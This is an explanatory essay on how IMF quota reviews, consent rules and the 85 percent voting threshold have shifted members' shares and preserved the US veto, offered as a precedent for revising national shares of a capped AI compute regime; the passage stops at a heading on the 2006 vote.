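# IMF quota reviews as a precedent for revising shares of capped AI compute

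## How IMF quotas work and how a review can change them

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is an organisation of 191 countries that lends to members in balance of payments trouble, meaning those that run short of the foreign currency they need to pay the rest of the world. Each member pays in a sum of money called its quota, which also determines most of its votes. The members must review all quotas at least every five years, and they have completed sixteen reviews since the IMF was founded in 1944. The record of these reviews is relevant to how nations that shared out a capped amount of AI compute would revise the shares once the largest holders could refuse.

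Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems, measured in chips or operations. A compute cap would be an agreed limit on total compute or its use, and a compute quota would be one state's share of that total. No such regime exists outside proposals, so any claim about revising compute quotas is an inference from those proposals and from bodies that already divide something valuable among states, such as the IMF. The IMF has a standing duty to review its members' shares, but its voting rule lets a single member, the United States, block any change to them.

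### The four jobs of a quota

The IMF states quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), which are its unit of account and a reserve asset that it can issue to members. One SDR was worth about $1.34 in December 2023. A quota has four functions, according to a statement of principles from the IMF (2026). It determines how much a member must contribute and, together with a small number of "basic votes", how much voting power the member has. It also guides decisions on how much the member may borrow, and it sets the member's share whenever the IMF issues new SDRs to all members.

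A quota contribution is more like a deposit than a fee. Members make no annual payments (IMF 2025), and they earn interest on any of their money that the IMF lends to others. A large quota therefore costs a country less than the word "contribution" suggests, which may be part of why members compete for larger quotas and rarely seek smaller ones.

The IMF sets members' normal borrowing limits as percentages of their quotas. An IMF guide from 2016 put the limit on certain loans at 145 percent of quota in a year and 435 percent in total, with "exceptional access" beyond that for members that met further criteria. Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*, put Ethiopia's four-year programme at roughly $3.4 billion, or 850 percent of its quota of SDR 300.7 million.

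The IMF allocates SDRs in strict proportion to members' quotas. If it issued SDR 100 billion to all its members, Ethiopia, with 0.06 percent of total quotas, would receive about SDR 60 million, and the United States, with 17.42 percent, would receive about SDR 17.4 billion.

Votes follow quotas closely but not exactly. The IMF fixes basic votes at 5.502 percent of all votes and divides them equally among members. Each member also gets one vote for each SDR 100,000 of quota. Ethiopia has 4,459 votes, of which 3,007 come from its quota and 1,452 are basic votes. Those 1,452 are nearly a third of Ethiopia's total, but the same number is less than 0.2 percent of the United States' total. Basic votes raise Ethiopia's share from 0.06 percent of quotas to 0.09 percent of votes, and they leave the largest members with voting shares slightly below their quota shares.

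A single quota may not serve all four of its functions well. *IMF quotas*, a chapter in a reference book on the Fund, argues that the functions are incompatible and that combining them has gradually eroded the whole system. *A Challenging Imperative* (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025) points out that the countries most likely to borrow have small quotas and little influence, and suggests that the IMF consider separating votes on governance from access to loans and SDRs. A poor country that wants more room to borrow has to seek a larger quota, which also brings more votes and so reduces every other member's share of the vote. A dispute over votes can therefore hold up funding that most members want the IMF to have.

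### The stages of a general review

Two bodies handle quotas. The Board of Governors, the IMF's highest authority, has one governor for each member country, usually the finance minister or central bank head, and normally meets once a year. The Executive Board runs the IMF's daily business. Members elect its 25 directors singly or in groups, and the directors work largely from papers by IMF staff and management. Ethiopia shares its director with sixteen other African countries, and together they have 1.40 percent of the votes.

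Under Article III of the IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, the Board of Governors must "at intervals of not more than five years conduct a general review" of quotas and propose an adjustment "if it deems it appropriate" (text as reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Bretton Woods and Related Agreements Act*, 1985). A review that leaves every quota unchanged therefore satisfies Article III, and the article contains no default adjustment if members fail to agree. By the count of Colodenco and colleagues, nine of the sixteen reviews raised quotas. The timetable has also proved flexible. In February 2020 the Governors closed the Fifteenth Review without an increase and gave the Sixteenth, which was due that December, three more years.

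A general review has to settle how much quotas should grow overall and how to distribute the growth among members (IMF 2023). The Sixteenth Review, which the Governors concluded in December 2023, is a good example because it went through every stage up to the vote and then stalled for a long time at the stage after it.

A review starts with IMF staff, who estimate how much the IMF may need to lend and gather data on each member's economy. A formula converts these data into a calculated quota share for each member, which guides the negotiation but is not binding. For the Sixteenth Review, the executive directors discussed the size of the IMF's resources and the distribution of quotas in six sessions between September 2021 and September 2023, according to the IMF's *Sixteenth General Review of Quotas* (2023). Consultations with governments took place during the same period.

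The Executive Board then needs only a majority of the votes cast to make a proposal. In 2023, the staff finished a proposal on 27 October to raise all quotas by 50 percent, and the directors approved it on 7 November. Such a proposal goes to the Governors as a draft resolution that lists every member's old and new quota. In this case they voted without meeting, and each governor had to accept or refuse the whole distribution rather than vote on each country's increase separately.

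Any change in quotas needs the approval of governors holding 85 percent of the total voting power, a threshold that the members arrived at in stages. Because the percentage is based on all votes rather than only those cast, not voting has the same effect as voting against. When voting closed on 15 December 2023, governors with 92.86 percent of the voting power had voted in favour.

A member's quota changes only after that member consents in writing to the new amount, which in many countries takes an act of the legislature. Under the resolution, no increase would take effect until members with at least 85 percent of all quotas had consented and enough lenders had also agreed to shrink the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), a set of standing credit lines from some members that let the IMF lend more without changing quotas. The Governors set 15 November 2024 as the deadline for consent and let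 the Executive Board extend it.

By 29 October 2025, nearly two years after the vote, 132 members with 72.78 percent of quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States, which holds 17.42 percent, had not. The other members together hold only 82.58 percent, which is less than the required share. A country large enough to defeat the resolution can therefore also hold up the quota increase afterwards by withholding consent. In May 2026 the Executive Board extended the deadline once more, to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026).

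The Governors choose this collective threshold themselves. The Articles require only that each member consent to its own quota change, so a resolution can set the threshold lower. The 2010 resolution on the Fourteenth Review required consent from members with 70 percent of quotas. But that package also depended on amendments to the Articles, which brought the effective requirement back up to 85 percent. In October 2025, two members had still not consented to the quotas that the Governors had approved for them in 2010.

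The change is complete when the member pays for its increase, which it must do within 35 days of consenting or of the collective conditions being met, whichever is later. It pays a quarter of the increase in SDRs or in other members' currencies that the IMF specifies, and the rest in its own currency. The Sixteenth Review set the United States' increase at SDR 41.5 billion, of which it would have to pay about SDR 10.4 billion in SDRs or foreign currency. A member with overdue debts to the IMF's general account can neither consent nor pay until it has cleared those debts.

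### Consent and dilution

Under Article III, a member's quota cannot change until that member consents. A member may accept a smaller quota, in which case the IMF refunds the difference within sixty days, but the other members cannot impose a cut, however large their majority.

A member's quota share is its quota divided by the sum of all quotas. That sum can grow without the member's consent, and the member's share then falls while its quota stays the same. Shares at the IMF fall through this dilution. Colodenco and colleagues note that members typically apply the formula to newly created quotas and do not use it to redistribute existing ones.

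Dilution has an arithmetical limit. Call the sum of all quotas Q, and take a member with share s, whose quota is therefore sQ. Suppose that a review raises the total by a fraction g, to (1 + g)Q, and that nobody accepts a cut. The member loses most if it receives none of the increase. Its quota is then still sQ, and its new share is

sQ / [(1 + g)Q] = s / (1 + g).

Any part of the increase that the member does receive leaves it above this floor. For a member that starts with 10 percent, a quota of 10 in a total of 100, the floor looks like this:

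| Growth of total quotas | New total | Member's quota | Lowest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 100 | 10 | 10 percent |
| 50 percent | 150 | 10 | 6.7 percent |
| 100 percent | 200 | 10 | 5 percent |

If total quotas do not grow, shares can change only if a member agrees to a cut in its own quota. A compute cap that held its total constant and let each state refuse a cut in its quota would presumably always face this constraint.

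The formula also gives the increase needed to reach a target share. To bring a member's share down from s to t, total quotas must grow by at least s/t − 1. If a member's share is twice its calculated share, for example, total quotas must double to bring it down to that level. If the members wanted every share to match its calculated share after one review, the minimum increase would depend on the most overrepresented member.

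This makes realignment, a change in quota shares that brings them closer to members' weight in the world economy, depend on how much money governments want the IMF to have. A government that prefers a small IMF slows realignment, whatever it thinks of the shares themselves. Repeated reviews help somewhat because their effects compound. If total quotas rose by 50 percent twice and the member with 10 percent received none of either increase, its share would fall to 4.4 percent.

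### Three ways to distribute an increase

How close a share comes to its floor depends on which members receive the new quotas. An equiproportional increase raises every quota by the same percentage and leaves all shares unchanged. A selective increase distributes the new quotas in proportion to members' calculated quota shares, so actual shares move towards the calculated ones. An ad hoc increase goes only to named members. A member may also request an ad hoc adjustment between general reviews, but the 85 percent rule still applies.

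A hypothetical fund has three members, A, B and C, with quotas of 50, 30 and 20. The formula gives them calculated shares of 40, 30 and 30 percent. A is therefore overrepresented by ten percentage points, C is underrepresented by ten, and B's actual share matches its calculated share.

| Increase | Quotas of A, B and C | Total | Shares of A, B and C (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 30, 20 | 100 | 50.0, 30.0, 20.0 |
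| Equiproportional, 50 | 75, 45, 30 | 150 | 50.0, 30.0, 20.0 |
| Selective, 50 | 70, 45, 35 | 150 | 46.7, 30.0, 23.3 |
| Ad hoc, 10, all to C | 50, 30, 30 | 110 | 45.5, 27.3, 27.3 |

The selective increase raises the fund's resources by half but closes only a third of the gap between A's share and the formula, because A, though overrepresented, still receives 40 percent of the new quotas. In general, a fully selective increase that raises total quotas by a fraction g moves a member's share from s to (s + gc) / (1 + g), where c is its calculated share. The gap between the member's actual and calculated shares shrinks to 1/(1 + g) of its original size, so even doubling total quotas this way would leave half of every gap in place.

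The ad hoc increase raises C's share more with a fifth of the money. Part of C's gain comes from B, whose share matched the formula and is now too small. Members whose shares roughly match the formula therefore have a reason to dislike ad hoc increases for others, even when they accept that the others deserve more. A review can combine the three kinds of increase, and much of the bargaining is over how much of each to use.

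The Sixteenth Review used only an equiproportional increase, which raises every quota by the same percentage. It provided for Japan's quota to rise from SDR 30.8 billion to SDR 46.2 billion and China's from SDR 30.5 billion to SDR 45.7 billion, which keeps Japan just ahead.

### Present shares and the power to block

Because of that choice, the quota shares below are the same under the old and new quotas, provided that every member takes up its increase. The amounts shown are the quotas before the increase.

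| Member | Quota (billion SDRs) | Quota share (percent) | Voting share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 83.0 | 17.42 | 16.49 |
| Japan | 30.8 | 6.47 | 6.14 |
| China | 30.5 | 6.40 | 6.08 |
| Germany | 26.6 | 5.59 | 5.31 |
| India | 13.1 | 2.75 | 2.63 |

The quotas and most of the quota shares come from the IMF, and Yaregal reported both percentages for the United States in August 2026. Colodenco and colleagues give the voting shares of Japan and China, while Germany's and India's are calculated from their quotas and the 1,452 basic votes. Colodenco and colleagues also compare these shares with the size of each economy, adjusted for differences in the cost of living. By that measure, China produces more than 18 percent of world output and Japan 3.5 percent, yet Japan has slightly more votes.

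Only the United States can block a proposal by itself, since the other members together hold just 83.51 percent of the votes. Japan, China and Germany together hold about 17.5 percent, so they could defeat a proposal if all three voted against it. European countries can also do so if they act as a group.

The consent rule protects the size of every member's quota equally, but it does not protect a member's share of the total. Germany, for instance, could not by itself stop the other members from doubling their quotas and shrinking its share, because they would need its consent only to change its own quota. A large holder can defend its share only if it has enough votes to defeat the proposal under the 85 percent rule.

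A fairly small dilution could end the United States' blocking power. If total quotas grew by about 10 percent, far less than the increase the Governors approved in 2023, and the United States took no part, its voting share would fall below 15 percent. But any such proposal would first need 85 percent of the votes, and the United States would still hold 16.49 percent, enough to block it.

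## How the United States kept its veto as its share fell, 1944 to 1999

The United States has been able to block changes in IMF quotas since the organisation opened, although its share of the votes has fallen by about half. It kept this power partly because members raised the majority needed for a change, and partly because US officials won conditions on when an increase could take effect. Other members' shares changed a good deal in these years. Oil exporters gained in the 1970s and Japan in 1990, and both times Britain gave up the most.

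### The formula of 1944

The founding conference met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944. Its quota formula came from the US Treasury, where a young economist named Raymond Mikesell advised Harry Dexter White, who led the American side. By Mikesell's account, he knew the ranking and rough sizes of the quotas his superiors wanted before he had a formula, and then looked for variables and weights that would produce them. This took "many calculations with a 1940s-style calculator", according to a passage from his memoir in Economist's View's *An Insider's View of the Bretton Woods Negotiations* (2006).

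The IMF's *Fund Finances*, a chapter of its official history, gives a similar picture. The formula had to produce a total of about $8 billion for the participating countries, and a ranking that was politically acceptable but still bore some relation to each country's place in world trade and finance. Mikesell did not derive it from theory or statistical estimation, and the Americans did not officially disclose it at the conference. It was:

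Q = 0.09 × (0.2Y + 0.5R + M + V) × (1 + X/Y)

Q is the quota, Y is national income in 1940, and R is the country's gold and dollar holdings in July 1943. M is average annual imports from 1934 to 1938, X is exports over the same years, and V is the gap between the best and worst export years. All are in dollars.

A country with an income of $1,000 million, reserves of $100 million, imports and exports of $100 million each, and a gap of $40 million between its best and worst export years would have a quota of 0.09 × 390 × 1.1, or $38.6 million. If all the trade figures doubled while income and reserves stayed the same, the quota would be 0.09 × 530 × 1.2, or $57.2 million, almost 50% more. Anyone free to choose the weights could therefore easily move trading nations up or down the ranking. The formula also mixed two purposes, since it counted both large reserves, a sign that a country can afford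 to contribute, and unstable exports, a sign that it may need to borrow.

Mikesell said of the formula that he would "sometimes apologize for it as my claim to infamy". He thought it survived largely because the IMF wanted new members to face the same conditions as the original ones. By the mid-1960s actual quotas had fallen far below the calculated ones, so the staff cut the formula's coefficients roughly in half. They also added more equations. By the early 1980s they were working with more than thirty, and the Executive Board kept five.

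*Money Has to Grow*, in a later volume of the IMF's history, describes a typical round of bargaining. It began with a list of calculated quotas, directors complained about what it meant for their countries, and the staff adjusted the equations until the complaints died down. Sometimes politics overrode the calculation altogether. When Russia joined in the early 1990s, its officials considered the staff's figures unacceptably low, and after some high-level intervention the Board gave it 3 percent of quotas, just below Canada's share.

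Actual quotas did not follow the formula for long, even though it had been designed to produce the desired quotas. In 1981, the staff scaled the calculated quotas to the same total as the actual ones and found that only 26 of 140 members had quotas within 20 percent of their calculated figure. Eight had less than half of it, and another eight had more than four times as much. The IMF history attributes these gaps to the practice of giving almost every member at least an agreed minimum increase at each review and adding only a few selective increases.

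### A falling share and a higher threshold

The founders gave each member 250 basic votes and one more vote for every $100,000 of quota. Changing quotas required four-fifths of all votes, so a member with more than 20 percent could block a change alone. The IMF history puts the United States at 36.2 percent of the vote in 1946, but that looks more like its share of quotas. A quota of $2.75 billion out of $7.5 billion, with basic votes for forty members, comes to about 33 percent of the votes, which was still enough for a veto.

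The share then fell as other members' quotas grew and new members joined, raising membership from 40 countries to 182 by 1999. The table's shares up to 1989 are calculated from quotas and basic votes, and later ones are published figures. The last column shows how far the US share was above the level at which the United States would lose its veto.

| Date | US voting share (percent) | Majority needed to change quotas (percent) | US margin (percentage points) |
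|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | about 33 | 80 | about 13 |
| 1966 | about 22 | 80 | about 2 |
| 1969 | about 22 | 85 in a general review, 80 otherwise | about 7, or 2 |
| 1979–80 | 19.8 | 85 | 4.8 |
| 1984–89 | 19.1 | 85 | 4.1 |
| 1998 | 17.8 | 85 | 2.8 |
| 2025 | 16.49 | 85 | 1.49 |

The threshold for changing quotas rose in two steps. The First Amendment to the Articles, reproduced in New Zealand Legislation (1968), took effect in July 1969. It required 85 percent for changes arising from a general review and left the threshold for other quota changes at four-fifths. The Second Amendment, which the Governors approved in April 1976, extended the 85 percent rule to all quota changes when it came into force in 1978.

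The usual explanation, that the United States insisted on these majorities to preserve its veto, fits the second step better than the first. In 1969 the United States could still block a change under the four-fifths rule, so the higher threshold mainly helped groups holding between 15 and 20 percent, such as the six countries of the European Economic Community. By 1979 the United States held just under 20 percent, so under the old rule it would have lost its veto over quota increases for individual members.

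The Second Amendment itself needed acceptance by members with 80 percent of the votes, but it also raised the requirement for later amendments to 85 percent, along with three-fifths of the members. The United States can therefore block any attempt to lower the threshold that gives it a veto. A compute agreement with the same pair of rules would presumably be just as hard to reopen, however far its largest holder's share of world compute had fallen.

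The growth of quotas also helped the United States somewhat. Each member's 250 basic votes stayed fixed while quotas grew nearly thirty-seven-fold, and basic votes shrank from 11.3 to 2.1 percent of the total, according to the G-24 (2023), a group of developing countries that coordinates positions on IMF matters. This shifted voting share away from members with small quotas, who lost the most, and toward those with the largest. Between 1979 and 1989 the US share of quotas fell by 1.6 percentage points, from 21.5 to 19.9 percent, but its share of votes fell by only about 0.7 points.

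### The risk of consenting late

The 85 percent rule did not fully protect the United States, because a member can also lose voting share if others take up their quota increases and it does not. The United States nearly lost its veto this way in 1980. The Governors had agreed in the Seventh Review to raise quotas by about half, and the increases were to take effect once members with 75 percent of quotas had consented. The United States, which held 21.5 percent, was waiting for Congress. If the others went ahead without it, its voting share would drop from nearly 20 percent to about 14.

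Jacques de Larosière, the IMF's managing director, decided to try to put the quota increases into effect before the United States consented, and his staff lobbied the other members not to wait. On 28 November 1980, Tunisia's consent brought the total to 75.15 percent, from 127 of the 133 eligible countries. The increases took effect the next day, and the United States consented in mid-December. The IMF history attributes the US consent partly to the pressure of an increase that was already in force, though the end of the US election season probably helped too.

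US officials did not run the same risk again. In the Ninth Review of 1990, the staff proposed a consent threshold of 70 percent. At the United States' request, the Board set it at 85 percent until the end of 1991 and 70 percent after that.

In the Eleventh Review, the Americans wanted an 85 percent participation threshold for the quota increase, with no time limit. If every other member had taken up its increase and the United States had not, the US voting share would have fallen from 17.8 percent to less than 13. In December 1997 Barry Newman, the US representative on the Board, also argued that the higher threshold would put pressure on Congress, and that an increase without the United States would bring in few extra dollars. Directors with 60 percent of the votes still preferred a 70 percent threshold. Canada's director suggested a temporary 85 percent rule, and Britain's representative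 suggested 70 percent plus the consent of the largest shareholder.

The majority could not insist on 70 percent, because its resolution needed 85 percent of the Governors' votes and the United States could defeat it. Michel Camdessus, by then the managing director, also preferred 70 percent but asked the directors to accept the American request for the sake of consensus. They did, which gave the United States the power to block the increases from taking effect, in addition to its veto over the Governors' vote. The increases began to take effect in January 1999.

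### The present margin

The United States holds 16.49 percent of the votes. It would lose its veto if that share fell by just under 1.5 percentage points, to 15 percent, because the other members would then hold the 85 percent needed to pass a decision. If quotas rose by another 50 percent, the United States would need roughly 13 percent of the new quotas to keep its voting share above 15 percent, compared with the 17.42 percent of quotas it now holds.

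Countries voting together can also block decisions that need an 85 percent majority, as the IMF's general counsel, Joseph Gold, pointed out in *A Report on Certain Recent Legal Developments in the International Monetary Fund* (1976), when these majorities were new. According to the vote counts in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025), the 27 members of the European Union now have 25.5 percent of the votes between them, well above the US share. The five largest, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, have 16 percent. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa fall just short of a veto with 14.1 percent, but would have 15.1 percent with Indonesia. These potential vetoes depend on the governments agreeing, which European governments did not always manage when their own ranks were at stake.

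### The oil exporters in the Sixth Review

Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, which left the exporting countries holding much of the money the IMF might want to lend. In January 1975 ministers on the Interim Committee, which guides the IMF's work, agreed to double the main oil exporters' combined share of quotas to about 10 percent, and not to let the combined share of other developing countries fall. The increase therefore had to come out of the industrial countries' share.

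Britain's share fell the most, from about 9.6 percent to 7.5, because its quota barely grew while total quotas rose by about a third. The US share fell from about 23 percent to 21.5. Among the countries that gained, Iran and Venezuela each ended up with 1.7 percent and Saudi Arabia with 1.5.

The IMF (1976) announced on 1 April that the Governors had approved the increases with the required 85 percent of votes, so members that stood to lose share had voted for the change. One reason was that the oil exporters could pay in currencies that the IMF was able to lend, which many developing countries could not. This still helped the exporters in the early 1980s, when most directors wanted to reduce the role of export instability in the formula, a change that would have moved quotas from oil exporters to industrial countries. De Larosière tried to dissuade them, mainly by arguing that the exporters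 were supplying a good part of the IMF's liquid funds, and the directors settled for a smaller reduction.

The increase was also part of a package. In January 1976 the Interim Committee widened every member's access to normal IMF loans by 45 percent with immediate effect, well before the new quotas came into force. A British minister told Parliament that the measure would mainly help developing countries but that Britain could use it too (Hansard 1976). The wider access had some value for Britain, which was losing share and might soon need to borrow.

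The United States got the Second Amendment, with its 85 percent majorities. The Governors approved it four weeks after the quota resolution, and Congress received the amendment and the quota increase in a single document. It is hard to say how far one was traded for the other, since the amendment also rewrote the rules on exchange rates and gold. Together, the two changes left the United States with a smaller share but a more secure veto.

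Not all of the exporters kept their gains. Saudi Arabia's quota doubled again in 1981, and by 1984 it was the sixth largest, at 3.6 percent of the total. After its revolution, Iran declined the increases offered in the next two reviews and fell from fourteenth place to twenty-seventh.

### Japan in the Ninth Review

Japan joined in 1952 with the ninth-largest quota and had risen to fifth by 1970. It stayed there for two decades while its economy became the second largest in the world. By the late 1980s it was also the leading government lender to the IMF. Japan's director at the IMF, Koji Yamazaki, complained in 1988 that the low quota put his government in an awkward position whenever it asked parliament for more money for the Fund.

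No one disputed Japan's claim, but governments disagreed over who would move down to make room, and in particular who would come fifth. Britain was willing to drop from second place to fourth but no further, and France refused to give up fourth. Directors agreed that developing countries should not lose share because of changes at the top. In January 1990 they took up a suggestion from the British and Spanish directors to fix a combined share for the Group of Seven (G7), the seven big industrial democracies, and let those governments divide it among themselves.

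The G7 finance ministers met in Paris in April and failed to agree. Two days later, also in Paris, forty countries agreed to set up the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, a new lender for the former communist countries. In the first week of May, Britain and France made a single deal covering both the bank and their IMF quotas. The bank's headquarters went to London and its presidency to Jacques Attali, an adviser to the French president, and the two countries shared fourth place in IMF quotas. Germany, which was about to absorb East Germany, moved up to share second place with Japan.

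| Member | Share before (percent) | Calculated share in 1987 (percent) | Agreed new share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.7 | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| Germany | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Britain | 6.9 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| France | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.5 |

Japan gained 1.4 percentage points and Britain lost 1.4. Britain's quota still rose by 19.7 percent in absolute terms, but the average rise was 50 percent and Japan's was 95. The deal closed less than half of Japan's gap with the formula. France, which was already almost exactly where the formula put it, ended up above its calculated share, because the two governments were bargaining over rank. The G7's combined share rose from 48.9 to 49.4 percent, so the other members gave up half a point to help settle a quarrel within the G7. (All of these shares were slightly lower by the time the increases took effect, because new members had joined.)

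South Korea also had a strong case and asked for an extra increase. Iran then asked for the same. The Board did not want to look political by granting one request and refusing the other, so both were dropped.

The United States kept its share almost unchanged and set its own terms. Most directors had wanted to double total quotas. The Americans resisted any large increase for more than two years, then offered 35 percent, then about 40, and finally agreed to 50. In exchange they demanded that the Fund be able to suspend the voting rights of members behind on their payments to it. This required an amendment to the Articles, and they did not have the votes to pass one on its own. So Thomas Dawson, the US director, announced in April 1990 that his government would not approve the quota increase unless the resolution tied it to the amendment. According to the IMF history, the others "had no real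 choice in the matter".

The Third Amendment now lets the IMF suspend a member's voting rights by a 70 percent majority. Linking the amendment to the quota increases also delayed those increases for every member. By the end of 1991, members with 66.7 percent of quotas had consented to the new amounts, but members with only 56.3 percent of the votes had accepted the amendment, short of the 85 percent it needed. Japan received its larger share in November 1992, after Congress acted and more than two years after the Governors had approved it. The United States failed to get one thing it asked for, a two-year delay to the next review, but that review ended in 1995 without an increase.

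### What voting-power indices add

A member's influence can differ from its share of the votes, and researchers most often measure the difference with the Banzhaf index. They take every possible combination of members that could vote in favour and count how often each member is critical, meaning that the proposal passes with that member and fails without it. A member's index is its count divided by the sum of all members' counts.

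In a hypothetical fund, members A, B and C have 50, 30 and 20 percent of the votes. If a proposal needs 51 percent, it can pass with A and B, with A and C, or with all three. A is critical in all three cases, while B and C are each critical in one, so the index gives A 60 percent of the power and the others 20 percent each. If the threshold is 75 percent, a proposal can pass only with A and B or with all three. A and B then each have half the power, and C has none despite its 20 percent of the votes. At 85 percent, all three must agree, and each has a third of the power.

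Petróczy ran this calculation for the 191 members of the Board of Governors at every threshold from 50 to 87 percent. Some of the results were:

| Percent | United States | Japan | China | Germany | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting share | 16.49 | 6.14 | 6.08 | 5.31 | 2.63 | 2.22 |
| Power at a 50 percent threshold | 23.26 | 5.54 | 5.49 | 4.84 | 2.43 | 2.05 |
| Power at an 85 percent threshold | 2.91 | 2.91 | 2.91 | 2.91 | 2.73 | 2.59 |

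The United States has considerably more power than its share of the votes under a simple majority, but its power appears to fall to Germany's level under an 85 percent threshold. This is because the method treats all combinations of members as equally likely. Very few random combinations reach 85 percent, and most of those pass it by a small margin, so losing any large member defeats the proposal.

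The United States has more power over quotas than Germany does. Real proposals reach the Governors after long negotiation, and nearly everyone votes for them. If every other member is in favour, a proposal passes with almost 95 percent of the votes when Germany refuses, but fails with 83.51 percent when the United States does. The index averages over thousands of unlikely splits, so it misses this case, which matters most in a quota review. It does show that the 85 percent rule makes the largest member much less able to get its own proposals through. According to Petróczy's summary of earlier research, Dennis Leech concluded in 2002 that the rule severely limits the IMF's ability to make decisions at all.

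Petróczy then looked for the threshold at which members' power would most closely match their voting shares. The best match was at 58 percent by two measures of total distance and by correlation. Judged by the worst mismatch for any single member, the best threshold was 60 percent, where no member's power and voting share differ by more than a factor of about 1.15. At 58 percent, the United States would have 16.94 percent of the power, close to its share of the votes. About 26 percent of all possible combinations of members could pass a proposal, compared with roughly half under a simple majority.

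A threshold of about 60 percent for quota reviews would end the American veto, as would any threshold up to 83.5 percent. At 60 percent, blocking a quota change would take more than 40 percent of the votes. The G7 countries, with 41.2 percent, could still block one if they all voted together, but with a threshold of 58 percent they would fall just short. China and the other underrepresented members would no longer need American consent, though they would need votes from many members whose own shares might shrink.

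A country's voting share and its voting power can even move in opposite directions. Petróczy cites a 1980 study by Jacob Dreyer and Andrew Schotter, which found that under the changes accompanying the Second Amendment, 38 countries would lose voting share but gain power on the Banzhaf index. Governments that bargain only over shares may therefore misjudge what they are getting, and Petróczy advises negotiators to discuss the threshold as well. But changing the threshold would require amending the Articles, and the United States can block amendments.

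## The 2006 increases for China, Korea, Mexico and Turkey

In September 2006 the Governors raised only the quotas of China, South Korea, Mexico and Turkey. These ad hoc increases, made outside any general review, added about 1.8 percent to total quotas. Rodrigo de Rato, the IMF's managing director, presented them as the start of a two-year reform. He had spent the summer visiting capitals to work out the package, according to ALAI's *Tinkering at the edges of governance reform* (2006).

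Earlier ad hoc increases for China and Saudi Arabia had each followed a particular event. *Was bringen Währungsfonds und Weltbank für China* (Garms, 1980) reported that the People's Republic of China took over the Chinese seat from Taiwan in April 1980, with a quota of only SDR 550 million. The Governors raised the quota to SDR 1.2 billion later that year at China's request. In early 1981 the IMF agreed in principle both to increase Saudi Arabia's quota and to borrow from it, according to the IMF's *Finance and Development* (1981). The loan was equivalent to $10.6 billion, according to *Saudi loan* (The Press, 1981). In February 2001, after Hong Kong's return to China, the Governors raised China's quota from SDR 4,687.2 million to SDR 6,369.2 million (IMF, 2001).

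Nothing comparable had happened to the four countries in 2006. Their case rested on the gap between their quotas and the formula.

### How the IMF settled on four countries

To close a third of every member's gap through a fully selective general increase, members would have had to raise total quotas by half, or about SDR 107 billion. The ad hoc increases closed a third of the gap for four countries with SDR 3.8 billion.

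The members also distrusted the five formulas then in use and wanted a new one, but had not agreed on what it should include. IMF staff worried that increases based on the old formulas might create new distortions. In the June 2006 paper *Quotas and Voice*, they therefore looked for countries that would count as underrepresented under almost any formula the members might later choose.

The staff started with the 25 members whose calculated quota share was at least 40 percent above their actual share. They then compared each country's quota share with its share of four variables the Executive Board was considering for a new formula: GDP, openness (payments to and from other countries), variability (how much foreign receipts and capital inflows fluctuate) and reserves. Under the strictest version of the test, a country had to be underrepresented on all four.

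Each figure in the table is the country's share on that measure divided by its actual quota share, so a figure above 1 means the country was underrepresented.

| Member | Existing formulas | GDP | Openness | Variability | Reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.76 | 1.52 | 1.71 | 1.01 | 5.20 |
| Korea | 3.31 | 2.19 | 3.08 | 3.26 | 7.03 |
| Mexico | 1.61 | 1.49 | 1.73 | 1.76 | 1.60 |
| Turkey | 1.66 | 1.46 | 1.62 | 3.71 | 2.39 |
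| Singapore | 4.81 | 0.65 | 3.24 | 5.21 | 7.96 |
| Ireland | 4.31 | 1.08 | 4.10 | 7.80 | 0.22 |
| Spain | 1.59 | 1.66 | 1.89 | 1.34 | 0.32 |
| Brazil | 0.71 | 1.01 | 0.64 | 1.32 | 1.12 |
| India | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 1.85 |

Only China, Korea, Mexico and Turkey passed all four measures, and China narrowly passed on variability. Singapore's quota was less than a quarter of what the formulas gave it, but it failed because its quota share was larger than its share of world GDP. Ireland and Spain failed only because their reserves were small, and euro members have less need for reserves. If the staff had required only three of the four measures, Singapore, Ireland and Spain would also have qualified.

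The strict test had a diplomatic advantage. In 1990 the Board refused both Korea and Iran rather than choose between them, but in 2006 it could point to a test that Korea passed and Iran did not.

### The size of the increases

A second staff paper, the IMF's *Quotas and Voice* (August 2006), gave three options for the combined increase. Raising total quotas by 1.5, 2 or 2.5 percent would have closed about 28, 37 or 46 percent of each country's gap. The Executive Board chose to close a third of each gap, according to its report to the Governors, *Quota and Voice Reform in the International Monetary Fund* (2006). The increases came to SDR 3,808.9 million, or 1.8 percent of the SDR 213.48 billion total.

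| Member | Old quota (million SDRs) | New quota (million SDRs) | Old share (percent) | Calculated share (percent) | New share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6,369.2 | 8,090.1 | 2.98 | 5.20 | 3.72 |
| Korea | 1,633.6 | 2,927.3 | 0.76 | 2.51 | 1.35 |
| Mexico | 2,585.8 | 3,152.8 | 1.21 | 1.93 | 1.45 |
| Turkey | 964.0 | 1,191.3 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

China Daily (2006) reported the same new share for China, citing the country's central bank. The other three new shares are calculated from the quotas. Korea's quota rose by 79 percent, far more than the others, because it started with the largest gap relative to its size. China received 45 percent of the combined increase, which moved it from just behind Saudi Arabia to sixth place, ahead of Italy.

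The four countries together gained about 1.7 percentage points of total quotas. The other 180 members lost the same amount between them, each giving up about 1.75 percent of its existing share. The United States' share fell from 17.38 to about 17.08 percent, Germany's from 6.09 to 5.98 and India's from 1.95 to 1.91.

The increases reduced every other member's share by the same proportion, whether that share was too large or too small. Saudi Arabia's share was three times its calculated share and Ireland's was less than a quarter of its calculated share, but both shrank at the same rate. Mexico's quota also overtook Brazil's, which had not changed.

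### The vote in Singapore

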